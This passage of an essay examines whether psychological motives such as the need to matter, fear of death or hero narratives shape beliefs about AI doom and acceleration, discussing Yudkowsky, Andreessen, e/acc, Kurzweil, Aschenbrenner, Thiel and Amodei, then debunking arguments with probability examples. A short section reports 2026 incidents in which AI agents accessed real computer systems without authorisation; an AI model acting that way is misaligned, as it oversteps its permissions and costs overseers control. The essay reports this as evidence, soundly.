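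This is a fair answer to people who confuse ambition with vanity. A surgeon may know that she is one of three people who can perform an operation and still think only of the patient. But Yudkowsky's account of his own thoughts is weak evidence about his motives, and he wrote the dialogue after the story had succeeded. Writers whose stories failed could have given Pat the same answers. The story's success is also little evidence of how well he judges AI, because he cannot test that judgement simply by publishing work and counting the reviews.

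The dialogue does not cover whether a wish to be a hero could affect a forecast. Such a wish would probably lead people to think that the danger was serious but that they had a good chance of preventing it, because a hero needs something to defeat and someone who wants to leave a legacy needs survivors. Valentine reports hearing in the community that "all that's left is to die with dignity". People who really believe this may still take pride in having seen the truth before others did, but they have given up the most rewarding part of the hero's story, which is winning.

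### Comfort and distress

Many people who have written about expecting an AI catastrophe say it makes them feel worse, which is not what we would expect if they believed in it for comfort. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes a 2015 wedding speech that looked forward to a world in which lovers would never need to die. The hope of living for thousands of years made the expectation of an early death from AI "all the more crushing". This fits Lifshin and colleagues' finding that people who do not believe in a soul tend to resist forecasts of extinction.

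Valentine remembers the rationalists of 2011 as excited and hopeful, with new groups forming in many cities and talk of a future among the stars. Some people may have joined in that hope, expecting technology to fulfil history, and then stayed as the forecasts became darker. Their wish to live for ever would help explain why they heard the arguments about AI risk, but not why they accepted such an unwelcome conclusion.

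Commenters on *Consider Chilling Out in 2028* described a range of experiences. One knew a student who planned to work on AI safety, took on far too much, had a complete breakdown and gave up. Another had needed about a decade to recover from despair but was now happier and more productive. A third usually felt fairly calm and kept drifting towards optimism until an announcement by an AI company made them re-examine the evidence. The commenters chose to write, so we cannot tell how typical these experiences are.

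Distress among people who work on AI risk is good evidence that they don't believe in it for comfort, but much weaker evidence that they don't believe in it to feel that they matter. A father caring for a sick child may be miserable and also more certain than ever that his life matters. Valentine thought some people seemed "excited and transfixed by the horror", and his comparison was with an addictive drug, which a person might seek out even though it hurts.

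In *Sam's Shortform*, the founder of PauseAI Phoenix, a local group that campaigns to pause AI development, describes breaking down in the shower one evening after finally feeling that the world was going to end. Sam resolved to do whatever would help most, which meant handing out flyers despite severe social anxiety. Sam expected mockery, but almost everyone was nice and the flyering was fun. The belief made Sam miserable, and the pleasure came from acting on it and meeting people. That kind of pleasure could help keep someone in a movement, but it came too late to explain why Sam believed in the danger.

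### Which way the dates move

Someone who wants history to reach its climax soon should readily move their predicted date earlier and be reluctant to move it later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. In the comments on *Consider Chilling Out in 2028*, Valentine wondered whether the group chose such an early date to frighten people. One of its members, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He said he now saw a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and that his estimate had moved later by about a year over the previous year.

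He also pointed to a footnote on the scenario's front page, which had said that the group's median estimates were somewhat later than 2027. In another comment, apparently also his, he wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have his timelines lengthening again, after they had failed to do so from 2020 to 2024. He does not sound as if he wanted the end to come sooner. But a date in 2028 would still leave him at the climax of history, so his relief does not show how he would feel if the date moved to 2150.

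The revision also fits Valentine's comparison with a looping sound. In mid-2024, Kokotajlo's even-chance date was about three and a half years away, and a year later it was still about that far off.

A forecaster with no motive at all could produce the same pattern. Suppose she thinks there is an 18% chance each year that such an AI will arrive, which gives it about an even chance of arriving within three and a half years. If a year passes without it and her estimate stays at 18%, her even-chance date moves a year later, as it will after every uneventful year. One such delay is almost no evidence about whether 18% was a sensible estimate. Fifteen would be much stronger evidence, because if the estimate were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of waiting that long. If she still said 18% then, without new evidence to support it, we should suspect that something other than the evidence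 was keeping the date close.

Changes in people's predicted dates are more informative when they go in both directions and people can give reasons for them. Between 2004 and 2007, another commenter predicted that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 the commenter had largely given up the prediction, because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then worried them somewhat, and a later version brought them back to the original dates. The progress of the technology can explain why someone would drop a belief and pick it up again, but a steady need for meaning cannot. The commenter was recalling this later, and a record made at the time would be better evidence.

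Several people told Valentine that January 2028 was too early for his test. One said most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected the crucial years to be 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against their forecasts. Valentine replied that a community avoiding the truth about itself would also ask for another ten years. Both points are reasonable, and the simplest remedy is for forecasters to write down now what they expect to see by 2028 if they are right.

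Valentine had not known about these later dates. Almost everything he heard came from people worried about the next few years. Commenters explained that early forecasts had attracted more attention, and that *AI 2027* had an animated website, a well-known blogger among its contributors and a YouTube video about it. One defended the emphasis on early dates because governments would need to act at once if those dates were right. Another doubted that this was why early forecasts spread. Retelling had given even a former insider a mistaken impression of what his community expected.

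A commenter suggested also looking at how much time people spend discussing dates. The commenter thought dates mattered far more to people drawn to stories of doom than they did for planning, so an obsession with dates would suggest an emotional motive. But dates do affect planning. Someone else pointed out that if funders expect the crucial moment within ten years, a project that needs thirty may get no money. Researchers would have to see whether people keep arguing about dates when the answer would not change what anyone does.

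### Costs, money and friends

People who make sacrifices for a belief probably hold it sincerely. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies backed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". Greed is a poor explanation for their support, because people whose salaries depend on AI have a financial reason to want its development to continue at full speed. But signing with a thousand others is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning alone. A sacrifice also doesn't rule out a need to matter, since significance quest theory predicts that people with that need will make sacrifices.

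Private decisions may be better evidence of belief than signatures. Valentine has heard people in the community say that they see no point in saving for retirement, or ask whether it is right to have children now. Someone who empties a pension fund for this reason is doing more than enjoying a good story, which is all Neil Levy suspects many people who talk about the apocalypse are doing. But forum comments about pensions are much weaker evidence than bank statements.

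Pay can more easily explain why people take a job than why they believe it is important. Grba notes that existential risk studies has attracted money from the technology industry, and a young philosopher who needs work may take a job in the field because it is funded. She may then come to accept her colleagues' arguments without any need to feel cosmically important. This would not explain people like Sam, who started a local campaign alone.

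Friendship probably matters at least as much. Valentine describes a community with parties, workshops and a shared purpose, and people who leave it may lose most of their friends. This gives members a reason to avoid open disagreement, whatever their friends believe. The community once offered mainly hope and later mainly fear, which suggests that people were drawn to its company either way.

The desire for status can also encourage the belief. If people in a group admire those who saw the danger early, a newcomer gains respect by seeing it too. Valentine complains that some members call outsiders "normies" or "NPCs", after the video game characters that no player controls, though one commenter doubted that respected members used such words and asked for examples. Groups can also reward the opposite view, and a sceptical programmer may enjoy feeling wiser than frightened colleagues.

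Some people seem to get enough purpose from the work itself, without needing to believe that advanced AI will arrive soon. One commenter had worked as hard as possible since about 2015, usually 50 to 70 hours a week, and expected to do much the same if advanced AI came five years sooner or fifteen years later, because there was so much worth building.

### The part evidence plays

People may also believe that AI is dangerous because they have seen good evidence for it. A commenter on *Consider Chilling Out in 2028* argued that Valentine's theory had become less plausible since 2023, when many leading researchers and executives signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics could no longer dismiss the worry as the sort of neat argument that persuades only amateurs. The commenter added that researchers had since found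 many concrete examples of AI systems misbehaving.

The incidents of 2026 added to this evidence. In several of them, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) accessed real computer systems without authorisation. A frightened person may exaggerate what such an incident means, but fear did not cause the access. An engineer who had never worried about AI could therefore become more worried after reading the records, whether or not she wanted to matter.

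The incidents show that people can lose control of current systems for a time, which is a more limited claim than decisive-age belief. They do not show that a future system will kill everyone, or that what people do in this century will settle everything after it. A person could accept all the evidence about the incidents and still expect companies and governments to get better at preventing them, as airlines did with crashes. So if a motive affects people's judgement, we should look for it mainly in how they reason from the incidents to conclusions about the fate of the world.

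Researchers could also use incidents to separate the explanations. If evidence drives people's worry, an incident should increase it about equally in people with a weak need to matter and people with a strong one. If the need biases how people read the evidence, worry should increase more in people with a strong need. Researchers would have to measure the need before the incident, since the belief can also cause the need.

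No published study seems to have measured death anxiety, the need for significance or felt meaning among people who work on AI risk. Critics infer these motives from what people write, and members of the community judge them by introspection. As a modest start, one commenter proposed giving people who worry about AI a standard mood questionnaire to see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, or better after changing their minds. Valentine welcomed the idea and offered to help design the study.

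People can feel worse and also feel that their lives matter more, so a better study would ask about both. It would question students before they encountered the arguments about AI risk, and again a few years later. It would also include people who work on other serious dangers, such as pandemics. If those who went into AI risk had started with a stronger need to matter than those who went into pandemic prevention, the critics would have their first direct evidence. If the two groups had started out alike, the need to matter might still help explain why people choose to work on great dangers, but not why some of them chose AI.

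## People who build AI or want it built faster

Like those who fear AI, many people who want it built faster believe it will soon be more powerful than anything else humans have made. Some have explained in manifestos, essays and lectures why they want it sooner, and readers can compare their reasons with the motives that psychologists have proposed. But writers looking for allies offer whatever they think readers want, so these works are better evidence of what appeals to an audience than of what privately motivates the writer.

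### A hero's journey without an end

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later a venture capital firm that invests in technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) praises "the Hero's Journey", by which he means rebelling against the status quo, conquering dragons and bringing the spoils home to one's community. The manifesto contains most of the seven elements that Rogers and colleagues looked for in people's life stories. Andreessen calls technologists conquerors, invites readers to become their allies, and urges them to transform themselves into people who can advance technology. He says technologists face a sixty-year campaign against technology, under names such as "existential risk" and "sustainability", and that their legacy will be descendants who live among the stars.

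Andreessen thinks markets and technology have raised living standards for hundreds of years and should go on doing so for ever, and he does not place this journey at the climax of history. He calls markets the ultimate infinite game, borrowing the writer James Carse's term for a game that never ends, as opposed to a finite game, which ends when somebody wins. He believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". His account offers readers a heroic role but no narrative closure.

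Andreessen's case for AI therefore barely depends on believing that he lives in a decisive age. He lists problems that people solved with earlier inventions, such as darkness with electric light and heat with air conditioning, and expects AI to solve many more. Someone could agree with all this and think that 2026 matters no more than 1926 did. Andreessen does expect an "intelligence takeoff" soon, which sounds more like a turning point. Meyer (2023) argues in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* that the manifesto is utopian, and a world of 50 billion people in which most goods cost as little as pencils does sound like a utopia. But people would approach it gradually, and no single generation would decide whether they got there.

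Andreessen mentions death mainly as something AI could prevent. He thinks AI could save people from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and he calls the deaths he thinks a slowdown would cause "a form of murder". He does not promise readers immortality.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for faster technological progress. A Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. According to wiki.neonvagabond.xyz's *Effective accelerationism*, Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out the movement's basic ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

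Jezos and bayeslord begin with a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. On their reading, matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn more of it into entropy, and futures with more of this kind of matter are exponentially more likely. Living things capture energy well and get better at it by reproducing and evolving, and intelligence helps them find more. States and companies, in this account, are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism directs resources to the ones useful to civilisation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should speed this process up, which they call following the "will of the universe".

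Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a likely future is not necessarily a good one. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who sees no reason to treat a woman's cancer, because the doctor believes the universe wants the nutrients in her body back in the soil. It is also unclear why a universe that tends towards more entropy should tend towards more intelligence, since a star produces far more entropy than a city does.

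The notes offer a great deal of coherence, since a single principle covers bacteria, companies and the human future. They also offer mattering on the largest possible scale, because a programmer who finishes a product a month early can think she has helped the universe along. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* shows how attractive this can be. It agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and expresses the hope that they will become cosmic engineers. But if the universe favours this future so strongly, it will probably come about without the programmer, who can at most affect how soon. This is close to the fulfilment form of decisive-age belief.

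Jezos and bayeslord do not offer her personal survival either. They have no particular loyalty to biological life and think intelligence will have to leave it behind to spread to the stars. They expect people will one day see attachment to the human form much as people now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. This future could give her symbolic immortality only if she thought of the machines as her heirs.

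It is hard to know how seriously to take the cosmic language. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". But the founders also said they had bonded over shared ideas about advancing civilisation. Some followers may really want to serve the universe, but others probably take part because they like new technology, enjoy the jokes and have made friends.

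### Living long enough

Andreessen takes his idea of accelerating progress partly from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that each technological advance helps bring the next one sooner. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, is unusually open about wanting to live to see the result. In *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman describe three stages, which they call bridges. Diet, exercise and supplements should keep readers alive until biotechnology can slow ageing, and biotechnology should keep them alive until tiny machines can repair their bodies indefinitely.

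In a 2024 interview, Kurzweil said he took about 80 pills a day. He expected that by the early 2030s medicine would give people back a year of life for every year that passed. If he dies too soon, he wants his body frozen. Kurzweil was 22 when his father died, and he has used his father's papers to build a chatbot that answers questions in his father's words.

Of these writers, Kurzweil shows the hope of literal survival most clearly. Unlike Andreessen, he needs the change to come while he is alive, which gives him a strong motive to expect it soon. But he extrapolated his dates from trends in computing. Since 1999 he has predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, so his prediction can soon be checked.

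In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no evidence in a collection of past predictions that people tend to predict that advanced AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die. If the wish to survive determined their forecasts, they would show this pattern, and older forecasters would give nearer dates. Kurzweil may still fit it. More than a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing.

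He gives his readers little chance to matter. He thinks wars and depressions have hardly disturbed the growth of computing power, so the future he describes will come whatever most people do, and his readers' main task is to stay alive until then.

### The few who see it coming

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling superintelligent AI at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page forecast. The forecast estimates that the computing power behind the best systems and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 10 in one year and 10,000 in four.

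OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, progress that Aschenbrenner compared to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He thought that by 2027 another jump of that size could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hundreds of millions of copies of it might then do ten years of AI research in a year or less.

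Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is a forecast that others can check. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment, his predictions for specific dates are more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. A need to matter cannot explain why he was right about computing.

The motive is easier to see in what Aschenbrenner writes about the people involved. He thinks that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understand what is coming, and that he is one of them. In his last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes that for the next few years "the fate of the world rests on these people". Belonging to so small a group could be attractive, given the earlier arithmetic about shares of influence. He also includes the reader, describing the few who are trying to hold things together as "you and your buddies and their buddies", so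 in the terms of significance quest theory he offers a network as well as a narrative.

Aschenbrenner does not sound as if he enjoys it. He says the burdens of history are heavy and "I would not choose this", and he quotes the physicist James Chadwick, who started taking sleeping pills in 1941 when he realised that someone would build an atomic bomb. This may be honest dread, but it also fits a hero's story, since Joseph Campbell's original version includes the hero refusing the call. Aschenbrenner also admits that he and the others may turn out to be "an odd footnote in history", which someone who only wanted to feel important might have left out.

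He says almost nothing about living for ever. He doesn't expect history to end, since he thinks the 2030s will be at least as eventful as the years before them. His version of the fork is mainly about whether free countries keep control of AI and whether humans keep control of it.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, believes in something much closer to a biblical last age. In September 2025 he began a series of four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and recordings soon leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes his argument that people who constantly hear about Armageddon will want protection from it. He argues that someone will then offer them "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament, and use their fear to create a world government that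 stops dangerous science. Thiel therefore thinks the Antichrist of this century will be an opponent of technology, and he calls Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's legionnaires.

Thiel sees two bad outcomes, as Fortune (2026) explains. People may get a one-world state under the Antichrist, or a collapse like Armageddon if the attempt to build that state fails. He hopes for a *katechon*, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and thinks the United States could become either the *katechon* or the Antichrist. He apparently does not want the end to come soon, and The Spectator's *'I want to stop the Antichrist'* takes its title from his own words. A wish to help delay the end therefore explains his lectures better than a wish for it to come soon.

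He offered his listeners a part too, telling them that "it's for people here to make choices", though he gave them no formula for making them. According to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile account based on transcripts, he also suggested that his hosts' Christian work in San Francisco might be more important than all other Christian work in the world combined. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he agreed that people had almost entirely forgotten the duty to watch for signs of the Antichrist, which would put anyone who takes it up again in a very small group.

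In one passage, Thiel asks how one man could take over the whole world when "he only has one lifetime to do that", and concludes that the Antichrist will have to be young and fast. This recalls Blumenberg's idea that people want the time of the world to fit within their own lifetime, except that here the Antichrist is the one trying to make it fit.

More ordinary explanations also account for much of this. According to The Nation (2025), Thiel has long worried that Western civilisation began to stagnate in the 1970s, and someone who believes this could oppose limits on technology without believing in any prophecy. He also complains that it has become hard to hide one's money, and counts tax treaties and financial surveillance as parts of an Antichrist-like system. David Gibson, a scholar of religion at Fordham University, sees a fairly standard American evangelical worldview behind the learned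 references, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*. The Blaze's *Peter Thiel has everything. Maybe he just wants to be 19 again* (2026) suggests that he misses the intellectual life he had as a student at Stanford.

In a lecture in Nashville, Thiel said that Donald Trump was probably not the Antichrist, but that the Antichrist could come to power if Americans chose badly in 2028, according to Qubit's *A világ egyik legbefolyásosabb techmilliárdosa szerint az Antikrisztus egy rossz amerikai elnök* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on reporting by Politico. His claim would be hard to disprove, because if the Antichrist does not come to power, he can say that Americans chose well.

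### Building and warning

Some heads of AI companies warn about the technology they are building. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also written about the temptation to treat the work as a sacred mission. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he said he was often put off by people who talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading others to salvation. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), he warned against thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way.

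Amodei rejects the tone but keeps much of the premise. In the first essay he suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and that people might live to about 150. In the second he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage that would test it as a species. He took that essay's title from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which the heroine wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence.

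In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Someone who only wanted the climax to come as soon as possible would be unlikely to propose this. But a slowdown that applied to every company would leave Anthropic near the front, and a leader who both builds AI and helps set its limits has an even larger part in the story. Amodei's warnings about grandiosity don't prove that he is free of it, since people can describe a temptation accurately and still give in to it.

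Leaders who worry about AI often argue that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build it anyway. That may well be true, but it is also flattering to believe, because it implies that their own participation is essential.

OpenAI's 2018 charter suggests a way to tell whether a leader cares more about the outcome or about his own part in it. In it, the company promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A leader who kept such a promise would lose money and credit, which would show that he cared more about the outcome. Failing to step aside would prove much less, because he might have good reasons not to trust any of his rivals.

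### Money, rival states and lives saved

Several of these writers stand to gain if AI grows quickly. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted an episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his forecast. Andreessen argues that innovation is philanthropic because, by the economist William Nordhaus's estimate, the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. But 2% of a trillion dollars is $20 billion, enough to give an investor a financial motive.

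People can also invest in AI because they already believe it will advance quickly. Aschenbrenner says he bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, which made sense if he already expected rapid progress. He would have lost a great deal if he had been wrong, so the bet is good evidence that he was sincere.

Commercial interest explains why someone would want fast growth and few rules. It explains less well why they would believe they live in a decisive age, since investors have made fortunes from ordinary products such as refrigerators, and a company's shares would be worthless if its product killed everyone. A dramatic forecast may still help to sell AI by making it seem extraordinarily powerful.

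Competition between states could also make people want to hurry. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the United States therefore has to build it before China does. If each government expects the other to continue, both have a reason to race even if both would rather go slowly. An official could accept this argument without wanting to be a hero or believing that the winner would control the long-run future, because a rival's military advantage would worry her enough to want to hurry even if it lasted only ten years.

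The hope of saving lives can also explain why someone wants AI built faster, without any hidden motive. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths, and anyone who believed this would have good reason to be impatient.

Andreessen makes this calculation sound easier than it is because he counts only the deaths that a delay would cause. If the extra year also lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8.2 million lives on average, given that about 8.2 billion people are alive. The delay would then be worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. A reduction of 0.05 points would not be enough on that same assumption. So two people who both want only to save lives can disagree about the pace because they estimate the danger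 differently.

### The same premise in two camps

Someone who moves from one camp to the other can still believe she has an important role in history. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to build superintelligent AI as quickly as possible, and later decided that it would probably kill everyone. A need to matter might help explain why AI interested him throughout, but it cannot explain why he changed his mind about the danger, since he could have felt just as important either way. Thiel has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* points out that he once funded Yudkowsky, whom he now calls a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

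The two camps differ more in what they offer people who fear death. Kurzweil's readers can hope to survive if they look after themselves and progress continues. People who expect a catastrophe may want a longer life just as much, as Singler's transhumanists did, but they think AI must be made safe first.

Self-interest could lead people who agree about the facts to disagree about how soon AI should arrive. Suppose that AI will cure ageing when it arrives, and that waiting ten years would reduce the chance that it kills everyone from 10% to 2%. A healthy 25-year-old who cares only about her own survival should wait, because she will almost certainly still be alive in ten years. An 85-year-old with the same priority may have only a one-in-five chance of living that long. He should want AI immediately, because his chance of surviving is 90% if it arrives now and about 20% if it arrives in ten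 years.

If fear of death leads people to support faster AI, older and sicker people should support it more than young, healthy people who think it equally dangerous. The difference should be largest among those who don't expect an afterlife. The experiments on life extension did not test this, but a survey could. The survey would also need a question about grandchildren, because many 85-year-olds would rather die of old age than take a 10% risk with their families' lives.

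## What a motive would show about whether the belief is true

Suppose a survey found that old people want AI sooner because they are afraid of dying. We would learn something about their motives, but nothing about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

### Causes and reasons

Someone who rejects a claim merely because of how people came to believe it commits the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that doctors associate with self-loathing. Some have suggested that his theory of alienation came from the disease. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt the theory for that reason. A critic has to find something wrong with Marx's arguments.

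In 1941 C. S. Lewis mocked a similar mistake, which he named Bulverism after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly. A comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that the Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while claiming to have only reasons himself.

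Lewis gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the man's arithmetic, because studying his hopes won't reveal his balance. If the arithmetic is wrong, his hopes may explain the mistake.

This is good advice for anyone who can do the sum. But a shopkeeper deciding whether to give the man credit, without ever having seen his accounts, should care whether he tends to exaggerate. Most people are in the shopkeeper's position when they hear that this century will settle the long-run future. They cannot check all the arguments, so they rely partly on the judgement of people who say they have.

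### When the origin of a belief matters

Kahane accepts that the origin of a belief can undermine it. If a woman decided what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief would be unjustified, because the result of the flip has no connection with the truth. He calls such a process off track. His more realistic example is a doting mother who would admire her son just as much whatever he did.

On Kahane's account, a debunking argument needs two premises. The first is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and the second is that this process does not track the truth. If both are true, the person's belief is unjustified.

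Showing that the process explains the belief is usually much harder. Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been a better musician, but that does not make his belief in relativity any less justified. Similarly, the bookkeeper of 1983 might never have joined the disarmament group if she had got her promotion. The missed promotion could explain why she started reading about nuclear weapons without explaining what she concluded. Even if she first believed in the danger because she liked the other volunteers, she may since have found good evidence for it. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the original motive also shapes the reasons a person finds later.

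Even a successful debunking argument does not show that the belief is false, and a critic may be able to debunk the opposite belief as well. The argument is strongest when a belief rests on intuition alone. The bookkeeper can support her view of the missiles with facts about their range and number. If she also feels that all of history has been leading up to her own time, she may have only the feeling to support this. If someone traced the feeling to her need to matter, she would have no reason left to trust it.

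### Lucky to be right

People can also discover that something irrelevant has influenced their own beliefs. *Irrelevant Influences*, by the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016), begins with G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those true because of how the world is. Harvard students mostly rejected it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might accept the distinction only because he had gone to Oxford.

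The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position could count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to the truth. Vavova shows what is wrong with this by imagining an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and conclude that they do. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video made half of the participants read the data that way, but they won't say which half you were in. You cannot reasonably reply that since pets do help, and you believe they do, you must have been in the lucky half.

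The experimenter might also have been influenced by hidden images, but she can ignore the possibility because she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have been told there is a 50% chance that you were. Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken, because it would lead to very general scepticism.

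A critic who says only that AI researchers' belief is flattering has shown that they could be wrong, but not that they probably are. The criticism has mostly gone no further than this, since nobody seems to have measured how much these researchers need to matter.

A student could get stronger evidence against herself. Suppose her university randomly assigned students to two reading groups that read the same papers on AI risk. Nearly everyone in one group came to expect a catastrophe, while nearly everyone in the other came to think the danger was exaggerated. She would be in much the same position as Cohen and should become less confident, even if she could find no flaw in her reasoning. But she could reasonably worry less if she knew that the other group had an unusually charismatic leader and hers had a dull one. Vavova makes the same point about Cohen, who would have had less reason to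 worry if Harvard's philosophers had been more charismatic than his own teachers.

### A judge with a motive

Vavova says that how far people should revise their beliefs depends on the details. An invented example with numbers shows how.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that this century will settle the long-run future. She asks a well-informed judge, who would believe the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The judge believes it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 19 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%.

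Now suppose the judge has a strong need to matter, and that this need leads half of the judges like him who would otherwise disbelieve the claim to believe it. If the claim is true, the chance that he believes it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If it is false, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, so his belief now raises her estimate only from 5% to about 8%. The table shows the results for weaker and stronger motives.

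| Disbelievers the motive converts | Chance he believes if the claim is true | Chance he believes if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 30% |
| A quarter | 0.85 | 0.325 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 8% |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

If she had already moved to 30% because of the judge and then learned of his motive, she should move most of the way back. But she should not go below 5%, however strong the motive is, because at worst the judge would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, and then his opinion is not evidence either way. A Bulverist would treat the motive as a reason to think the claim false. That would make sense only if the judge were more likely to believe the claim when it was false than when it was true, and a wish to matter gives no reason to expect this.

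She may also be unsure whether the judge has the motive. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he has the motive that converts half of disbelievers, her estimate should be 12%, the same as if he certainly had a motive that converts a quarter of them.

The judge might also give her an argument. Once she has checked it, it has the same force whoever wrote it, and it could move her estimate far above 30% or far below 5%. But a motive can still affect which arguments she hears. A man who hopes he is rich may add up his deposits correctly but forget a large withdrawal, and someone who checks only his addition won't notice. So she should also ask for arguments from people who want the claim to be false.

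### When only believers join

If three judges with no motive had each reached their opinion separately, and all three believed the claim, her estimate should rise from 5% to about 96%. She might be tempted to reason this way about a research field where everybody agrees.

Suppose 1,000 students examine the arguments. If the claim is true, 800 find it convincing, and if it is false, 100 do. A tenth of those convinced go on to work in the field, and none of the others do. The field then has 80 members if the claim is true and 10 if it is false, but in both cases all of them believe it. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her estimate should stay at 5%.

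None of the members needs to have a motive or to have reasoned badly. She would learn a lot if she could survey all 1,000 students. She might also learn something from the size of the field, but only if she knew how many people had considered joining and how much the available salaries had affected their decisions.

Kahane mentions a similar doubt about philosophers, which he takes from Tim Mulgan. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers think this example refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are not convinced by it, but few of them become professional philosophers, which may partly explain why philosophers agree.

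Selection can make disagreement with a group more informative. Suppose half of the people who believe AI is extremely dangerous refuse to work for AI companies, and everyone else is willing to. Using the same figures as for the judge, the probability that a randomly chosen employee believes in the danger would be about 0.67 if it were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio for an employee's belief in the danger would be nearly 13 instead of 8, because believers would be more likely than sceptics to stay away.

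### Reasons to want the belief to be false

People can also have motives to disbelieve that they live in a decisive age. An ordinary future is more comfortable to think about than extinction, especially for people who do not expect an afterlife. A sceptic may enjoy being the only calm person in a frightened group, and an investor may lose money if governments decide that a technology is dangerous.

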